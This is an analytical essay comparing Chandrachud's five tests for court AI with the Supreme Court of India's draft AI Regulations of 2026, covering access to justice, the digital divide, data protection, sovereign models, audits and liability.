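Some people hope AI will bring legal help to those who have never had any. Hindustan Times argued in November 2026 that AI could help ordinary Indians find out what the law requires, establish facts and understand their rights before a dispute begins. *Tech, AI must help make justice more accessible* (Mohanty, 2026) reports that the present Chief Justice shares this hope.

A week before Chandrachud's speech, the senior advocate Rajshekhar Rao said that "access to a chatbot is not access to justice" at the Jabalpur conclave where Justice Bagchi proposed his AI courts. Roy, in *Access to a chatbot is not access to justice*, reports that Rao also warned about translation, because one misunderstood word can change the basis of a judgment. A voice chatbot like Jugalbandi translates twice, so this mistake can happen at either step. But Rao also said AI could widen access to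 justice. At the same event, the chief justice of the Madhya Pradesh High Court, Alpesh Kogje, cautioned that AI must not create new barriers for ordinary people, according to Pahwa (2026), in *AI Must Not Create New Barriers For Common Man To Access Justice*.

Rao is right that information is not a remedy. A tenant who learns from a chatbot that her eviction is illegal still needs someone to file the case and a judge to hear it. But many people would get no advice without a chatbot, and Rao's remark doesn't show that no advice is better.

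The answer depends on what happens when the chatbot is wrong. If a labourer's employer pays him with a cheque that bounces, he must send the employer a written demand within 30 days of hearing from the bank before he can bring a criminal complaint. If a chatbot tells him he has 90 days, he may lose the chance to bring one. A company that got the same answer would have a lawyer to correct it. The people with the most to gain from a chatbot are therefore the least able to catch its errors, which is a good reason to have it pass any question involving a deadline to a Tele-Law lawyer.

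AI can also help people who don't use it themselves. For *Generative AI and Legal Aid* (2024), Chien and Kim gave 202 American legal aid professionals access to AI tools, and about 90% of those who responded reported being more productive. People tend to overrate their own productivity, and the finding may not transfer to Indian legal aid lawyers. But the client doesn't need a phone or English, and a lawyer can check the output. This arrangement meets even the strictest reading of the fourth test if the lawyer uses the saved time to take on more clients.

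Governments may come to treat chatbots as a substitute for lawyers. Sahdev (2026) argues in *Supreme Court AI rules* that automation is making human attention a luxury for the rich and leaving everyone else to deal with machines. His examples are banks, insurers and employers, and he thinks the courts' draft rules protect people well by comparison. But legal aid seems exposed to the same pressure. At 6.46 rupees a head, a finance department could easily decide that an app meets the need. That would be worse than the inferior AI for the poor that Chandrachud feared in 2024, because only the rich would have lawyers.

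### When the network is at fault

A tool can fail this test even if its code has no defects. A filing app might work well in Chennai but be useless in a hill district where the signal drops every afternoon. The test concerns whether a court should use the tool, and a court in that district should not make people depend on it.

Averages can hide this kind of failure. In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020), Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar report a large randomised trial in Jharkhand, where the state began requiring fingerprint checks from people collecting subsidised food. The average household lost little beyond extra time and trouble, but households that had not previously registered an ID received 10% less. A court that measured only average filing time would miss a similar loss, so it should compare rejections and delays for app, help-desk and paper filings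 in each district.

Responsibility for a bad connection is divided among the telecom company, the government that funds the network and the developer, who could at least let users save a draft offline. A litigant who misses a deadline cannot pursue all three. The court should answer to her, because it chose to rely on the app and it alone can keep a counter open or extend the time. Indian law already allows filing on the next working day if the court is closed on the last day for filing. Courts could apply the same rule whenever the filing system is down.

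The Supreme Court of India's draft Regulations are vaguer. Regulation 13 requires courts to design and operate AI systems to expand equitable access. It also calls for "specific attention" to ensuring that AI does not create or widen digital divides, and that rural, poor and linguistically diverse communities get a fair share of the benefits. Its ambition is close to that of the third reading, but it does not guarantee an offline route or set a measure of success. Regulation 6(2) also bans systems that introduce bias on grounds including language and economic status. An English-only app might breach this ban if "bias" covers a service that some people cannot use.

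Regulation 8(2) requires "clear and documented lines of accountability" for every AI system. The committee of judges that approves the system is responsible for ensuring them. The draft's definitions make a supplier accountable to the court, but the supplier's listed duties, such as accuracy, fairness and security, do not mention reaching people who are offline. A person shut out by the app could not use the complaints procedure in regulation 52, because exclusion is not a prohibited use. She might complain to the new national Apex Body, which can hear grievances about AI but can only recommend action.

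The impact assessment that every system needs before approval would be the natural place to catch the problem early. Regulation 35 lists what the assessment must cover at a minimum, including training data, bias, security and explainability, but it omits digital access. The draft separately defines an ethical impact assessment by reference to all its general principles, so a careful committee would consider regulation 13 anyway, but it is possible to complete the list without asking how a person with no phone would file. If the list also required an answer to that question and the name of the officer who must keep the alternative working, litigants would have someone to hold responsible.

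## Protecting court data and building Indian databases

When help-desk staff scan a petition for someone without a phone, the court becomes responsible for all the information it contains about that person. Chandrachud's fifth test is that courts protect sensitive data through what Jha words as "secure systems and sovereign databases". Prokerala adds that he wanted AI models developed in India. Neither source gives his reasons, and the wording combines aims that require different measures.

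### Four kinds of protection

Each of these protections can fail while the other three hold:

| Protection | What it means | How it can fail alone |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Only people with a proper reason can read the data | A clerk with a valid login reads a neighbour's divorce file |
| Security | Outsiders cannot break in, alter the data or lock it | Criminals lock a court's files for ransom without reading them |
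| Storage in India | Every copy stays on servers in the country | A supplier keeps a backup in Singapore, encrypted with a key that only the court holds |
| Indian ownership of the model | An Indian body built and controls the AI model | A court runs a downloaded American model on its own servers |

Storing data in India did not protect the All India Institute of Medical Sciences, a leading public hospital in Delhi, from a ransomware attack in November 2022. The attack disabled the hospital's servers for about two weeks, although they ran the government's own hospital software.

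Storing data in India also gives less legal protection than it seems to. Under the American CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with a warrant or similar order can obtain data that a US company controls, even if the server is in Mumbai. A court can protect stored files by encrypting them and keeping the key. That doesn't work as well for AI, because a model normally needs readable text, and whoever runs the model could in principle read it too.

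### A child's statement in a public chatbot

Suppose a clerk in a special court for sexual offences against children has to summarise the day's papers, which include a sealed statement by a nine-year-old witness. The clerk pastes the statement into a free public chatbot and asks for a five-line summary.

1. The browser encrypts the statement and sends it to the chatbot company, whose servers may be abroad. The encryption keeps out eavesdroppers, but the company's server decrypts the text.
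2. The model writes the summary. Answering does not change the model, so another user cannot extract the statement from it at this stage.
3. The company saves the conversation in the clerk's account, where anyone holding the clerk's unlocked phone can read it. Automated filters may well flag a description of child abuse and send it to a human reviewer.
4. Depending on the account's settings, the company may train later models on the conversation. Models sometimes memorise passages, though they are less likely to repeat one they have seen only once.
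5. The clerk deletes the conversation. Companies usually erase deleted chats after a set period, but a court can stop them. In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright suit. The order stayed in place until September.

The child's confidentiality is lost at the first step. The clerk has disregarded the order sealing the statement, and the Protection of Children from Sexual Offences Act 2012 requires the special court to prevent disclosure of the child's identity during the trial. In Kerala, the clerk would also breach the High Court's 2025 policy, which instructs district courts to avoid cloud-based AI tools that the High Court has not approved. Chambers and Partners reports that the policy also requires data to stay in India.

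The Supreme Court of India's draft Regulations, if adopted, would set a more specific rule. They treat a witness's identifying details as "sensitive judicial data" and any computer system outside the court's direct control as an "external system". Regulation 48(1) forbids moving such data to an external system without express written authorisation from the body that approves the court's AI. The clerk would breach this rule as soon as the statement reached the company, even if the company deleted it immediately.

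If the company then trained a model on the statement, that would also fall under regulation 20(1)(a), which bans training on personal data without approval. The difference matters to the child's family because the complaints procedure in regulation 52 covers only uses that regulation 20 prohibits. To use it, the family would have to show what the company did with the text, which they would be unlikely to know, or argue that the chatbot was an "undisclosed" AI system. No clause requires the court to tell a witness that her statement has leaked.

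Removing the child's name first would help but might not be enough, because a statement that mentions her village, her school and an uncle's job could still identify her to anyone who lives nearby.

If the clerk instead uses a model on the High Court's own server, the statement travels over the court's network, and the server processes it in memory and returns the summary. The text never reaches an external system, and the court decides whether to save it, how long to keep it and who may read it.

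An administrator could still read the server's logs, and an intruder could steal them. Business Standard reports that Chandrachud wanted courts to record each use of AI. This could add to the risk, because a record that included the pasted text would be another copy of the sealed statement. Recording the user, time, tool and case number would be enough for most checks.

Providing an approved AI tool helps protect court data. The Chief Justice warned that a ban would drive AI use underground, Hindustan Times reported, and this applies to clerks as much as to judges. A clerk with forty documents to summarise and no approved tool has an obvious reason to use a public chatbot.

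### Data protection law in late 2026

India has a general privacy statute, Parliament of India's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023), but most of it was not yet in force when Chandrachud spoke. The government issued the accompanying rules in November 2025 and staggered their start, as Bar and Bench's *Centre notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025* explains. The Act follows the same timetable, which appears in ICAI's *Short title and commencement*, a page from India's institute of chartered accountants:

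| Start | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Definitions; the Data Protection Board, which will enforce the Act |
| November 2026 | Registration of consent managers, services through which people control their consents |
| May 2027 | Duties of those who process data, people's rights over their data, transfers abroad, exemptions |

The courts' exemption is in section 17, which takes effect on 13 May 2027 according to Mynd Solution's *Section 17*. The Act therefore imposes no security duty on courts in late 2026, so they need no exemption.

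Until then, a set of 2011 rules on sensitive personal data stays in force. Nishith Desai Associates' *India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* notes that the Act will replace these rules, and Taxmann's *India's DPDP Act and Rules 2025* puts the related changes to the Information Technology Act in the May 2027 phase. But the 2011 rules bind companies, so they could apply to a court's supplier and not to the court. The child's main protections now are the sealing order, the 2012 statute and the constitutional right to privacy.

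From May 2027, courts and tribunals will be exempt from much of the Act where processing personal data is "necessary for the performance" of their judicial functions, under the text in ICAI's *Section 17. Exemptions*. They will not need consent, and people will have no right under the Act to make them correct or erase data. They will also be exempt from the special rules on children's data and the limits on transfers abroad. Everything TMT's *Part V* explains that two duties will remain: courts must answer for compliance with the parts of the Act that still apply, and must take reasonable safeguards against data breaches. Under the 2025 rules, those safeguards include encryption or masking, access controls, logs and backups.

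Much of the exemption is sensible. A court cannot ask an accused person's permission to record the evidence, or let the losing party erase the judgment. But the exemption also removes the duty to tell people when their data has leaked, and withholding that information does not seem to help a court decide cases.

The word "necessary" limits the exemption. Pasting a sealed statement into a public chatbot is hardly necessary when the clerk could have read it. If the exemption does not apply, the court would have to tell the child's family about the breach. Oddly, the family could have a stronger right to be told about a leak through an unauthorised chatbot than about one through the court's approved tool.

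The Act does not generally require anyone to keep data in India. Surya (2023), in *The Digital Personal Data Protection Bill, 2023*, observed that the Bill allowed transfers abroad except to countries the government names. Parliament kept that approach. Chandrachud's test is stricter than the Act on this point.

### Suppliers and security under the draft

Regulations 10 and 47 require courts' AI systems to follow the principles and provisions of the 2023 Act. Since the Act exempts courts from most of its duties, these two regulations add less than they appear to. Regulation 54 gives the Act priority in any conflict, but an exemption doesn't prohibit courts from protecting data better than the Act requires, so the draft's own, more detailed rules should still apply.

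Regulation 15 requires layered security for the confidentiality, integrity and availability of court data, so it covers alteration and loss as well as leaks. Regulation 48 adds yearly security audits and limits access to people who need it. It also directs courts to prefer the system that uses less personal data when two would do the job, and to anonymise data before training as far as feasible.

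Private suppliers need written approval under regulation 46. Their contracts must bar them from using court data for other purposes, and from retraining models on it without the AI Committee's written consent. The contracts must also allow inspections and specify who pays for a breach. If a supplier develops a tool using court data or resources, the court gets ownership or a perpetual free licence.

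Contracts must require "on-premise or sovereign cloud deployment" for sensitive data, but the draft does not define a sovereign cloud. The law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas reads the clause as requiring data to stay in India. On that reading, an American company's data centre in Mumbai might qualify, although American authorities could still demand the data. The definition should cover where the server is, who can read the data and whose orders they must obey.

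The draft's definition of sensitive judicial data is ambiguous too. DSCI, an Indian industry body for data security, interprets it in its *Brief on Draft Regulations for Use of AI in Courts, 2026* as personal data whose unauthorised disclosure may cause harm. The wording could also cover every detail that identifies a party, witness or lawyer, even if disclosing it would cause no harm. A court would then need written permission to send a list of advocates' names to an outside server. Both readings protect the child's statement.

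Suppliers must also provide "complete technical documentation" of a system's architecture and training data, a less noticed requirement that may cause them more trouble. The largest AI companies seldom disclose their training data in full, and an Indian firm that adapts someone else's model may not have the information. Applied literally, the clause could exclude much of the market, including some of the Indian products it might be expected to favour.

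The draft also keeps audits in-house and forbids courts to share source code or datasets with outside auditors. This reduces the number of people who could leak them, but few courts employ specialists who can test AI systems by attacking them. National Law University, Jodhpur's *Recommendation on the Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts* (2026) proposes a reasonable compromise in which vetted outsiders could test how a system behaves while access to its code stayed restricted. It also points out that a yearly audit is of little use if a supplier updates its model every week, and recommends cancelling a tool's approval whenever the model changes materially.

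### The case for Indian databases and models

Surya Kant, the present Chief Justice, has explained the idea more fully than the reports of Chandrachud's speech do. At Oxford in June 2026, he said the courts were exploring an "indigenous AI ecosystem", according to The Pioneer's *Considerable emphasis on Swadeshi jurisprudence* (2026). ("Swadeshi" means "of one's own country".) He wanted technology to take account of India's constitutional values, languages, institutions and social conditions, and courts not to depend only on imported models and assumptions.

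Another argument is that a foreign supplier can withdraw its service. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored them about a week later, after Nayara went to the Delhi High Court. A court system that relied on one foreign model for transcripts could lose access to it for reasons unrelated to any Indian case.

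A sovereign database of judgments serves a different purpose from secure storage for sealed statements. The database must be complete and its text authentic, because software that checks for fabricated citations needs a reliable source to compare them with. It does not need to be secret, since published judgments are already public.

India already has much of this database. In January 2023, while Chandrachud was Chief Justice, the Supreme Court put its official law reports online for free, starting with about 34,000 judgments. It also began to give judgments neutral citations, which are reference numbers that do not depend on any publisher. Private Indian services such as SCC Online and Indian Kanoon also hold large collections. Collecting reliable texts from thousands of district courts in many languages is harder, and those texts contain far more private detail about ordinary people.

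### Indian tools and models so far

The National Informatics Centre (NIC), the central government's software agency, developed LegRAA (Legal Research Analysis Assistant), according to *AI Tool for Judges Undergoes Pilot Tests*. This research assistant for judges was still in pilot testing in July 2026. National Law University, Jodhpur describes the older SUPACE as still experimental five years after its launch. In comments on the draft Regulations, JNU, a public university in Delhi, objected that the draft does not examine the record of systems already in use. That record would be the best guide to whether publicly built tools work in practice.

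The government also supports general-purpose Indian language models. In 2025 it chose Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru company, to build a national model with subsidised computing power. In early 2026 Sarvam released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training). BharatGen, a publicly funded consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, builds models for Indian languages and has adapted one for law.

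*BhashaBench V1* (2025), by Devane and colleagues, tested AI models on questions from Indian examinations, in English and Hindi. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered about 76% of the legal questions correctly, and models generally did better in English than in Hindi. Newer models will score higher, and the exam questions don't test translation or the ability to find the right precedent. Still, the gap between the languages supports Surya Kant's concern about linguistic diversity. An Indian model could narrow the gap, but only a comparison on real court papers would show whether a particular model does.

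### Accuracy against secrecy

Requiring an Indian model may mean accepting a less accurate one. Suppose a court translates 10,000 pages a month, and a leading foreign model makes a serious mistake on 1% of them and the best Indian model on 3%. If human checkers catch four-fifths of the mistakes, 20 faulty pages a month get through with the foreign model and 60 with the Indian one, and each could mislead a litigant or a judge.

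The court can't choose a model from these invented figures alone, because one breach could expose thousands of sealed statements at once. But it could send published judgments to the most accurate model available and process sealed papers with a model on its own server. The fifth test concerns sensitive data, so it gives little reason to refuse a better translation of a judgment that anyone can read. Staff would sometimes misclassify a document, so papers not yet classified should go to the court's own server by default.

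Models that anyone can download weaken the trade-off further. Developers in several countries publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. A court can copy the weights to its own machines, disconnect those machines from the internet and use the model without sending anything to its developer. The model also stays the same until the court replaces it, so the objection about weekly updates does not apply. A foreign company would have built the model, so this arrangement would not meet a strict demand for Indian models, but it would protect the child's statement better than an Indian company's public chatbot.

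Courts could obtain the hardware, but it is expensive. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, or 50 if engineers compress each parameter to half a byte. One high-end AI chip can hold the compressed version, but serving a whole state's courts would take many more. The e-Courts fund of Rs 53.57 crore for future technology comes to about Rs 2.1 crore for each High Court, and a single server with eight such chips can cost more than that. Courts would also need engineers to install updates and watch for intruders. A downloaded model may have hidden flaws or political biases, so it needs testing as much as a rented one does.

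### Who controls a sovereign system

The strongest objection to a sovereign system is that the state would control it. NIC is part of the information technology ministry, and the government is a party to many cases. If a judge hearing a challenge to a land acquisition asked LegRAA three times for precedents that increase compensation, anyone who could read those queries would learn which way the judge was leaning before the landowner did. NIC already supports the courts' case software, but the software mostly records what has happened in a case, while research queries can reveal what a judge is thinking.

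The University of Oxford's *India AI Justice Atlas* also describes the government's use of AI to improve crime-tracking systems and connect them with prison and forensic databases. Section 17(2)(a) of the 2023 Act will allow the central government to exempt state bodies on grounds such as national security and public order. The law firm ELP argues in *Government Exemptions and the Balance between Privacy and State Interests* (2026) that the Act's design may prevent the Data Protection Board from independently checking this power. If an exempt body held court records, the litigants named in them could lose most of the Act's protection.

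The draft's definition of an external system helps protect court data, perhaps by accident. Courts do not own NIC's servers, so a court needs written authorisation to send sensitive data to them unless it manages or directly controls them. National Law University, Jodhpur would exempt NIC and approved sovereign clouds from the definition, provided that they were still bound by court protocols. This would save paperwork, but courts would no longer have to ask who at NIC can read a judge's queries. A standing authorisation with conditions would save nearly as much work. The conditions could require encryption keys held by the court, short retention of queries, and an access log that records every access and can be inspected only by the court's own staff.

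If the official database of public judgments omitted or altered a ruling, every research tool that relied on it would repeat the mistake. The Supreme Court could reduce this risk by publishing the whole collection for download, with a digital signature on each judgment. Universities and private publishers could then keep their own copies, and anyone could detect a changed paragraph.

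## How the tests compare with the Supreme Court's draft rules

In early December 2026, neither Chandrachud's tests nor the Supreme Court's draft Regulations bound any court. If the Court adopts the draft, the Regulations will settle matters that a speech could leave open, such as who approves a tool and what a litigant can do when it goes wrong. They will also give courts a different rule from Chandrachud's for deciding which tools to allow.

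### From draft to law

Before the draft, the e-Courts computerisation programme set the main national limits on AI in courts. According to a ministerial answer published by the Parliament of India, courts could use AI only in the areas outlined in the project report for the programme's third phase. The chair of the e-Committee had also asked six High Court judges, assisted by technical experts, for recommendations.

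The Supreme Court's AI Committee published its draft of 57 regulations on 3 June 2026. The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026) links the draft to judges' concerns about non-existent cases, some of which had influenced judgments. The Committee first gave the public until 20 June to comment, then extended the deadline to 15 July after stakeholders asked for more time. On 18 July, Telangana Today's *CJI Surya Kant calls for stronger judicial infrastructure, more district court judges* (2026) reported the Chief Justice's assurance that the judiciary would adopt AI through a regulated framework.

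The Court appears not to have issued a final version by early December. Jagran still called the rules a draft on 24 November, and Prokerala reports that Chandrachud did the same four days later. By June the Court had only invited comments, though The Pioneer described the rules that month as "recently notified". Notification is the later step that would bring them into force.

That step would take at least 26 decisions under regulation 1. The Chief Justice of India chooses the starting date for the Supreme Court. The chief justice of each of the 25 High Courts chooses the date for that court and for the courts and tribunals within its jurisdiction, and may start different provisions on different dates. A litigant in Chennai could therefore have a right to notice of AI use months before a litigant in Patna.

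The Bombay High Court's start date would apply to the Mumbai bench of the National Company Law Tribunal, which cited the invented precedents, but regulation 33(4) puts national tribunals under the Supreme Court's AI Committee. If the High Court adopted the rules first, the bench would have to follow them even though the Supreme Court, whose committee would administer them, had not yet adopted them.

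The Kerala High Court's policy of July 2025 already binds the state's district judges, their staff, interns and law clerks. It limits them to approved tools, forbids them to use AI to reach findings or decide cases, and requires courts to record each use. Anyone who breaks the policy may face disciplinary action, which the national draft never mentions. Kerala could probably keep most of its policy under the draft, because regulation 33(3)(c) lets a High Court's AI Committee add local directions consistent with the national minimum standards.

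### Who would approve and check a tool

The Supreme Court of India's draft rules would create three main institutions, including a national Apex Body that would set minimum standards. It would have at least 12 members, including six judges, a senior official from the information technology ministry, experts in finance and cybersecurity, and at least one advocate. The draft describes the body as "permanent, full-time", although the six judges would presumably still be hearing cases. The list of members includes no district judge and nobody to represent litigants.

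The Supreme Court and each High Court would also have an AI Committee of at least three judges, which would meet at least every three months. An AI Secretariat, headed by an officer of district judge rank, would do the daily work. A new tool would go through these stages:

1. The approving body receives a technical and ethical impact assessment of the tool.
2. It may order a trial in an isolated environment, where the tool's output cannot affect a real case.
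3. It approves the tool in writing for a specific purpose, and the court enters the tool in its AI Register.
4. A nominated officer supervises the tool and may accept, change or reject its output.
5. The court audits the tool at least once a year, and the Secretariat records any incidents.
6. If the tool fails, the court switches to a manual or other alternative, and the Secretariat informs the AI Committee within 24 hours.

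The definition of an incident sensibly includes a substantial risk of harm as well as actual harm, so a fake citation that a judge catches before signing an order should count. High Courts would also have to share what they learn from incidents with one another. But the officer supervising the tool is responsible for reporting errors, and may be reluctant to document a failure of supervision.

Testing is a bigger weakness, because the trial is optional and has no pass mark. A committee could approve a transcription tool without knowing how often it omits the word "not". Once the rules take effect, the approving body has six months to prescribe a format for impact assessments. It could save time by starting from existing work such as DAKSH's *AI for Justice* (2026), a report on AI adoption in Indian courts that includes assessment tools.

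Existing tools would get more time, because the Secretariat would have a year to review them under regulation 41. If a High Court brought the rules into force in January 2027, a tool already in use there could run until January 2028 before anyone had to check whether it complied.

It is also unclear who has the final say on approving AI systems. Regulation 24 lets the Apex Body approve them for courts, while regulation 33 gives each AI Committee the same power within its own jurisdiction. The draft doesn't specify whether a High Court needs both approvals or what happens if the two bodies disagree.

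### Independent audits and training

Andhrajyothy reported that Chandrachud also proposed independent audits and training for district judges, which would fill gaps in his five tests. Independent audits could catch problems that a court overlooks because it wants a tool to reduce its backlog, and training could teach judges that chatbots invent cases, so that they know to check for them.

The draft conflicts with the first proposal because regulation 38 keeps audits in-house. The AI Secretariat would supervise trials, approve some administrative tools and keep the incident records. Its senior member would sit on the AI Committee, which would approve the rest. An audit that found a serious fault in a tool could embarrass the people who approved it.

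Regulation 12 may offer a solution, because it requires "independent oversight" of uses that pose a higher risk to liberty, legal rights or the integrity of judicial outcomes. A High Court could meet this requirement by having university researchers test the tool in the court building, without taking any code or data away. The final rules should expressly allow this.

The draft goes further than Chandrachud on training. Regulation 49 requires regular, structured training for all judges, advocates and court staff who have to use AI, including those in district courts. The training must take account of linguistic diversity and cover hallucinations, bias, data protection and how to report incidents.

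However, the draft sets no minimum hours of training and does not require people to complete it before using a tool. India has about 21,000 district judges and far more advocates, so training everyone could take years. A simple safeguard would be to give judges access to an approved research tool only after they complete a short exercise in spotting fake citations.

### When the two rules disagree

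Chandrachud's rule, as Jha reports it, excludes a tool that fails even one test.

The draft works in two stages. Regulation 20 prohibits some uses absolutely, however beneficial they might be. These prohibitions cover most of what the first two tests require, but only parts of the tests on disclosure and data, and none of the test on access.

For everything else, the approving body weighs benefits against risks. Regulation 12 requires AI use to be proportionate to the nature, complexity and risk of the task. A riskier use needs more safeguards but need not be refused. Regulation 16 directs courts to seek out AI tools that "demonstrably" improve access, reduce delay or increase efficiency, and creates a presumption in favour of responsible adoption "unless proved otherwise". Anyone who restricts or refuses a tool must give written reasons and go no further than the concern requires.

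Regulation 17, titled "Innovation over Restraint", encourages adoption over restraint only when all other things are equal, so it is milder than its title suggests.

The requirement to give reasons may have more practical effect. A committee must give written reasons for refusing a use listed in regulation 19, such as translation, but not for approving one. Committee members with many applications to deal with at a quarterly meeting would find it easier to approve them.

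Chandrachud's rule and the draft are most likely to lead to different decisions when evidence is missing. Suppose a High Court wants to use a filing app in a hill district, and nobody has measured how it affects people without phones. Under Chandrachud's rule, the court could not use the app yet, because it has not passed the fourth test. Under the draft, the committee could point to faster filing elsewhere and approve the app unless someone proved that it would do harm, and the people most likely to be harmed are the least likely to send the committee evidence.

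The tests and the draft rules can also give different results for a tool with a large benefit and a narrow flaw. Suppose a translation program works well, but its server is not secure enough for sealed papers. Applied strictly, Chandrachud's rule would exclude the program until someone fixed the server. The draft would favour a narrower restriction, such as using the program only on published judgments. This difference disappears if each test applies to a particular use of a tool, which keeps the rule strict without depriving litigants of a harmless service. Translating published judgments would then pass the fifth test, and translating sealed statements would fail it.

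The draft is sometimes stricter than the five tests, for example on accuracy. A transcription program that got every tenth word wrong could pass all five if a judge made the decisions, the parties knew about the software, everyone could obtain a transcript and the data was safe. Chandrachud asked for human checks separately, but none of his tests covers accuracy. The draft's impact assessment must cover the risk of error, so a committee would have grounds to refuse the program. The first half of Chandrachud's rule, that a tool which passes all five tests deserves a place, is therefore much weaker than the second half.

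The draft rules also differ from Chandrachud's tests by letting a Chief Justice relax their requirements. Regulation 56 allows this for any provision outside regulation 20, for a particular court, tool or situation, as long as the general principles remain intact. A Chief Justice could therefore relax the yearly audit or the detailed duty to notify parties. Some flexibility is useful in an emergency, such as a flood that closes a courthouse, but regulation 56 also applies outside emergencies and sets no time limit.

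### One tool under both rules

Automated checking of new filings for defects is a good tool to compare under both approaches, because Chandrachud and the draft both list it among the suitable uses of AI. Suppose a High Court wants software to look for missing signatures, missing annexures and unpaid fees, with an official deciding whether to object. Chandrachud's tests would call for the following evidence:

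| Test | Evidence needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A human decides | Written procedure showing that an official makes each objection and a judge settles any dispute about a legal deadline | Passes |
| No liberty scores | List of everything the software calculates | Passes on a sensible reading |
| Litigants know | Wording of the notice telling them that software raised the defect | Passes if the notice reaches them |
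| Access | Mistaken objections and delays, counted separately for online and help-desk filings | Depends on the figures |
| Data security | Server location, list of people who can read filings, results of security tests | Passes if the system is secure and under the court's control |

Document-checking software often works with probabilities, so it might calculate a 93% chance that a bail application has no signature. Read literally, Jha's summary of the second test could prohibit this as a probability score in a matter of personal liberty. The tool should pass, however, because the score is about the document and does not predict anything about the accused. The draft rules avoid the problem by defining risk scoring as an estimate of a person's future behaviour. If the software wrongly flags a defect, the delay could still keep someone in jail for longer, so the court should register bail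 applications at once and let lawyers correct any defects afterwards.

The fourth test needs figures from a trial. Suppose the court compares the software with its officials on 10,000 filings that have no defects. Lawyers uploaded 8,000 of them as clean files, and help-desk staff scanned the other 2,000 from paper. The officials wrongly object to 3% of the filings in each group. The software wrongly objects to 1% of the uploaded filings but 6% of the scans. Suppose also that the officials who review the software's objections don't notice these mistakes.

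| Who checks | Mistaken objections, online | Mistaken objections, help desk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials check everything | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Software checks everything | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Software checks online filings, officials check scans | 80 | 60 | 140 |

Using the software for everything would spare 100 litigants a mistaken objection, but it would double the number of mistakes for people who depend on the help desk. Under Chandrachud's rule, the tool fails the fourth test, and the overall improvement does not make up for that. Under the draft, a committee could approve the tool because it reduces errors by a third. Regulation 13 would require the committee to give "specific attention" to the digital divide, but the draft does not specify how much weight to give the harm to people who depend on the help desk.

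Chandrachud's rule works better here because it would make the court look for another arrangement. The third row has the fewest mistakes, and neither group does worse than before. Online filers would still face mistaken objections less often (1%) than help-desk visitors (3%). To keep those visitors from losing time or money, the court could list cases by their original filing date and let people answer an objection by phone. The tool should then pass the fourth test, and the draft rules would also weigh in favour of approving it.

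If the court could not find such an arrangement, the choice would be harder. Keeping the officials would mean 100 more mistaken objections overall, but it would protect a smaller group from 60 additional ones. That could still be right, since losing a day's wages hurts a labourer more than a second upload hurts a law firm. But a pass-or-fail test cannot determine how much protection would justify the extra mistakes.

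Chandrachud does not say who should examine this evidence, although his call for independent audits suggests someone outside the court. Under the draft, the High Court's AI Committee would decide whether to approve the tool. The Secretariat could not use its faster approval route because filings contain names and addresses, and that route is only for administrative tools that involve no personal data.

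At first, an official would have to verify the software's output. Because the draft classes defect-checking as administrative, regulation 8(3) allows the Secretariat to certify the tool as reliable later, and officials would then no longer have to check each objection. The software could then begin issuing mistaken objections that nobody reviews. The court should publish the error rates for both groups before removing the human check.

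The draft might not cover much simpler software. PIB lists electronic scrutiny of defects among the e-Courts programme's earlier digital tools and treats AI as a later addition. A program that only checks whether someone has filled in a box probably falls outside the draft's definition of AI, even though a wrong rejection would do the litigant the same harm.

### Criticism of the draft

LiveLaw's *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (2026) summarises the main message of the Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association as a call for caution in deploying AI, which is hard to reconcile with a presumption in favour of adoption. The association's warning that administrative tools can affect litigants' rights is also a good criticism of Chandrachud's first test, which would not stop software from rejecting an urgent petition as long as a judge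 eventually decided the case.

Other critics focused on liability. In *Analyzing Liability In 2026 Draft Regulations For Using Artificial Intelligence In Courts*, Meshram and Kumar (2026) welcomed the draft as a landmark and suggested improvements. Regulation 8 holds officers accountable but does not specify a penalty. Supplier contracts, to which litigants are not parties, must protect the court against claims arising from defective software and divide liability between the court and the supplier.

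Suppose defective software delays a shopkeeper's application to stop the demolition of his shop, and the shop is demolished before a judge reads it. The court could recover its own losses from the supplier, but the draft gives the shopkeeper no right to compensation. He would have to bring an ordinary claim, and judges' legal immunity for their judicial acts could block part of it. Chandrachud's tests don't provide for compensation either, because they cover whether a court should use a tool, not who pays when it fails. A small compensation fund, financed by suppliers, would help such people without requiring them to prove which line of code caused the failure.

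Enforcement is another shared weakness. The complaints procedure in regulation 52 doesn't cover permitted uses, as the Surat accountants pointed out. It also sends a party to the same court that used the system, and regulation 52(1) sets no deadline for a decision. The court may make "appropriate orders", but the draft doesn't specify whether that includes reopening the case.

Regulation 52(2) could partly solve this problem by letting High Courts set procedures for grievances "arising from the use of AI", a phrase wide enough to include permitted tools. A High Court could use it to give litigants a deadline and a hearing before a different judge. But the power is optional, so protection would vary from state to state. The draft is still clearly stronger on enforcement than Chandrachud's tests, despite its faults, because the tests have no complaints procedure.

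A sponsored feature in Open magazine objects that the draft assumes all courts are equally ready for AI. It cites a 2024 Department of Justice report that found 41% of court support staff had no working computer and nearly a third of court complexes had no video-conferencing. It also cites a 2023 survey, from when Chandrachud was Chief Justice, in which 10% of courts had no internet connection.

The figures may have improved since. The draft is also more flexible than its critics suggest, because High Courts can choose their own starting dates and add local directions. Chandrachud's tests suit uneven conditions fairly well, since a tool can pass in one court and fail in another. But strict tests could leave the poorest courts without any AI unless the government first paid for computers and connections.

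Sahdev's complaint that the draft protects nobody outside the courtroom applies equally to Chandrachud's tests. It is not a strong argument against either, because regulations on court processes should not set rules for banks and insurers.

The gap matters more where another institution's AI affects a criminal case. According to the University of Oxford, Indian prosecutors use AI to help analyse witness testimony. The draft would bar AI from scoring a witness's credibility in court, but a similar analysis in the prosecutor's office could influence which witnesses the court hears. Regulation 43(3) would require prosecutors to declare AI used to prepare documents or evidence for the court. If they dropped a witness because of an AI analysis, that analysis might never appear in anything they filed.
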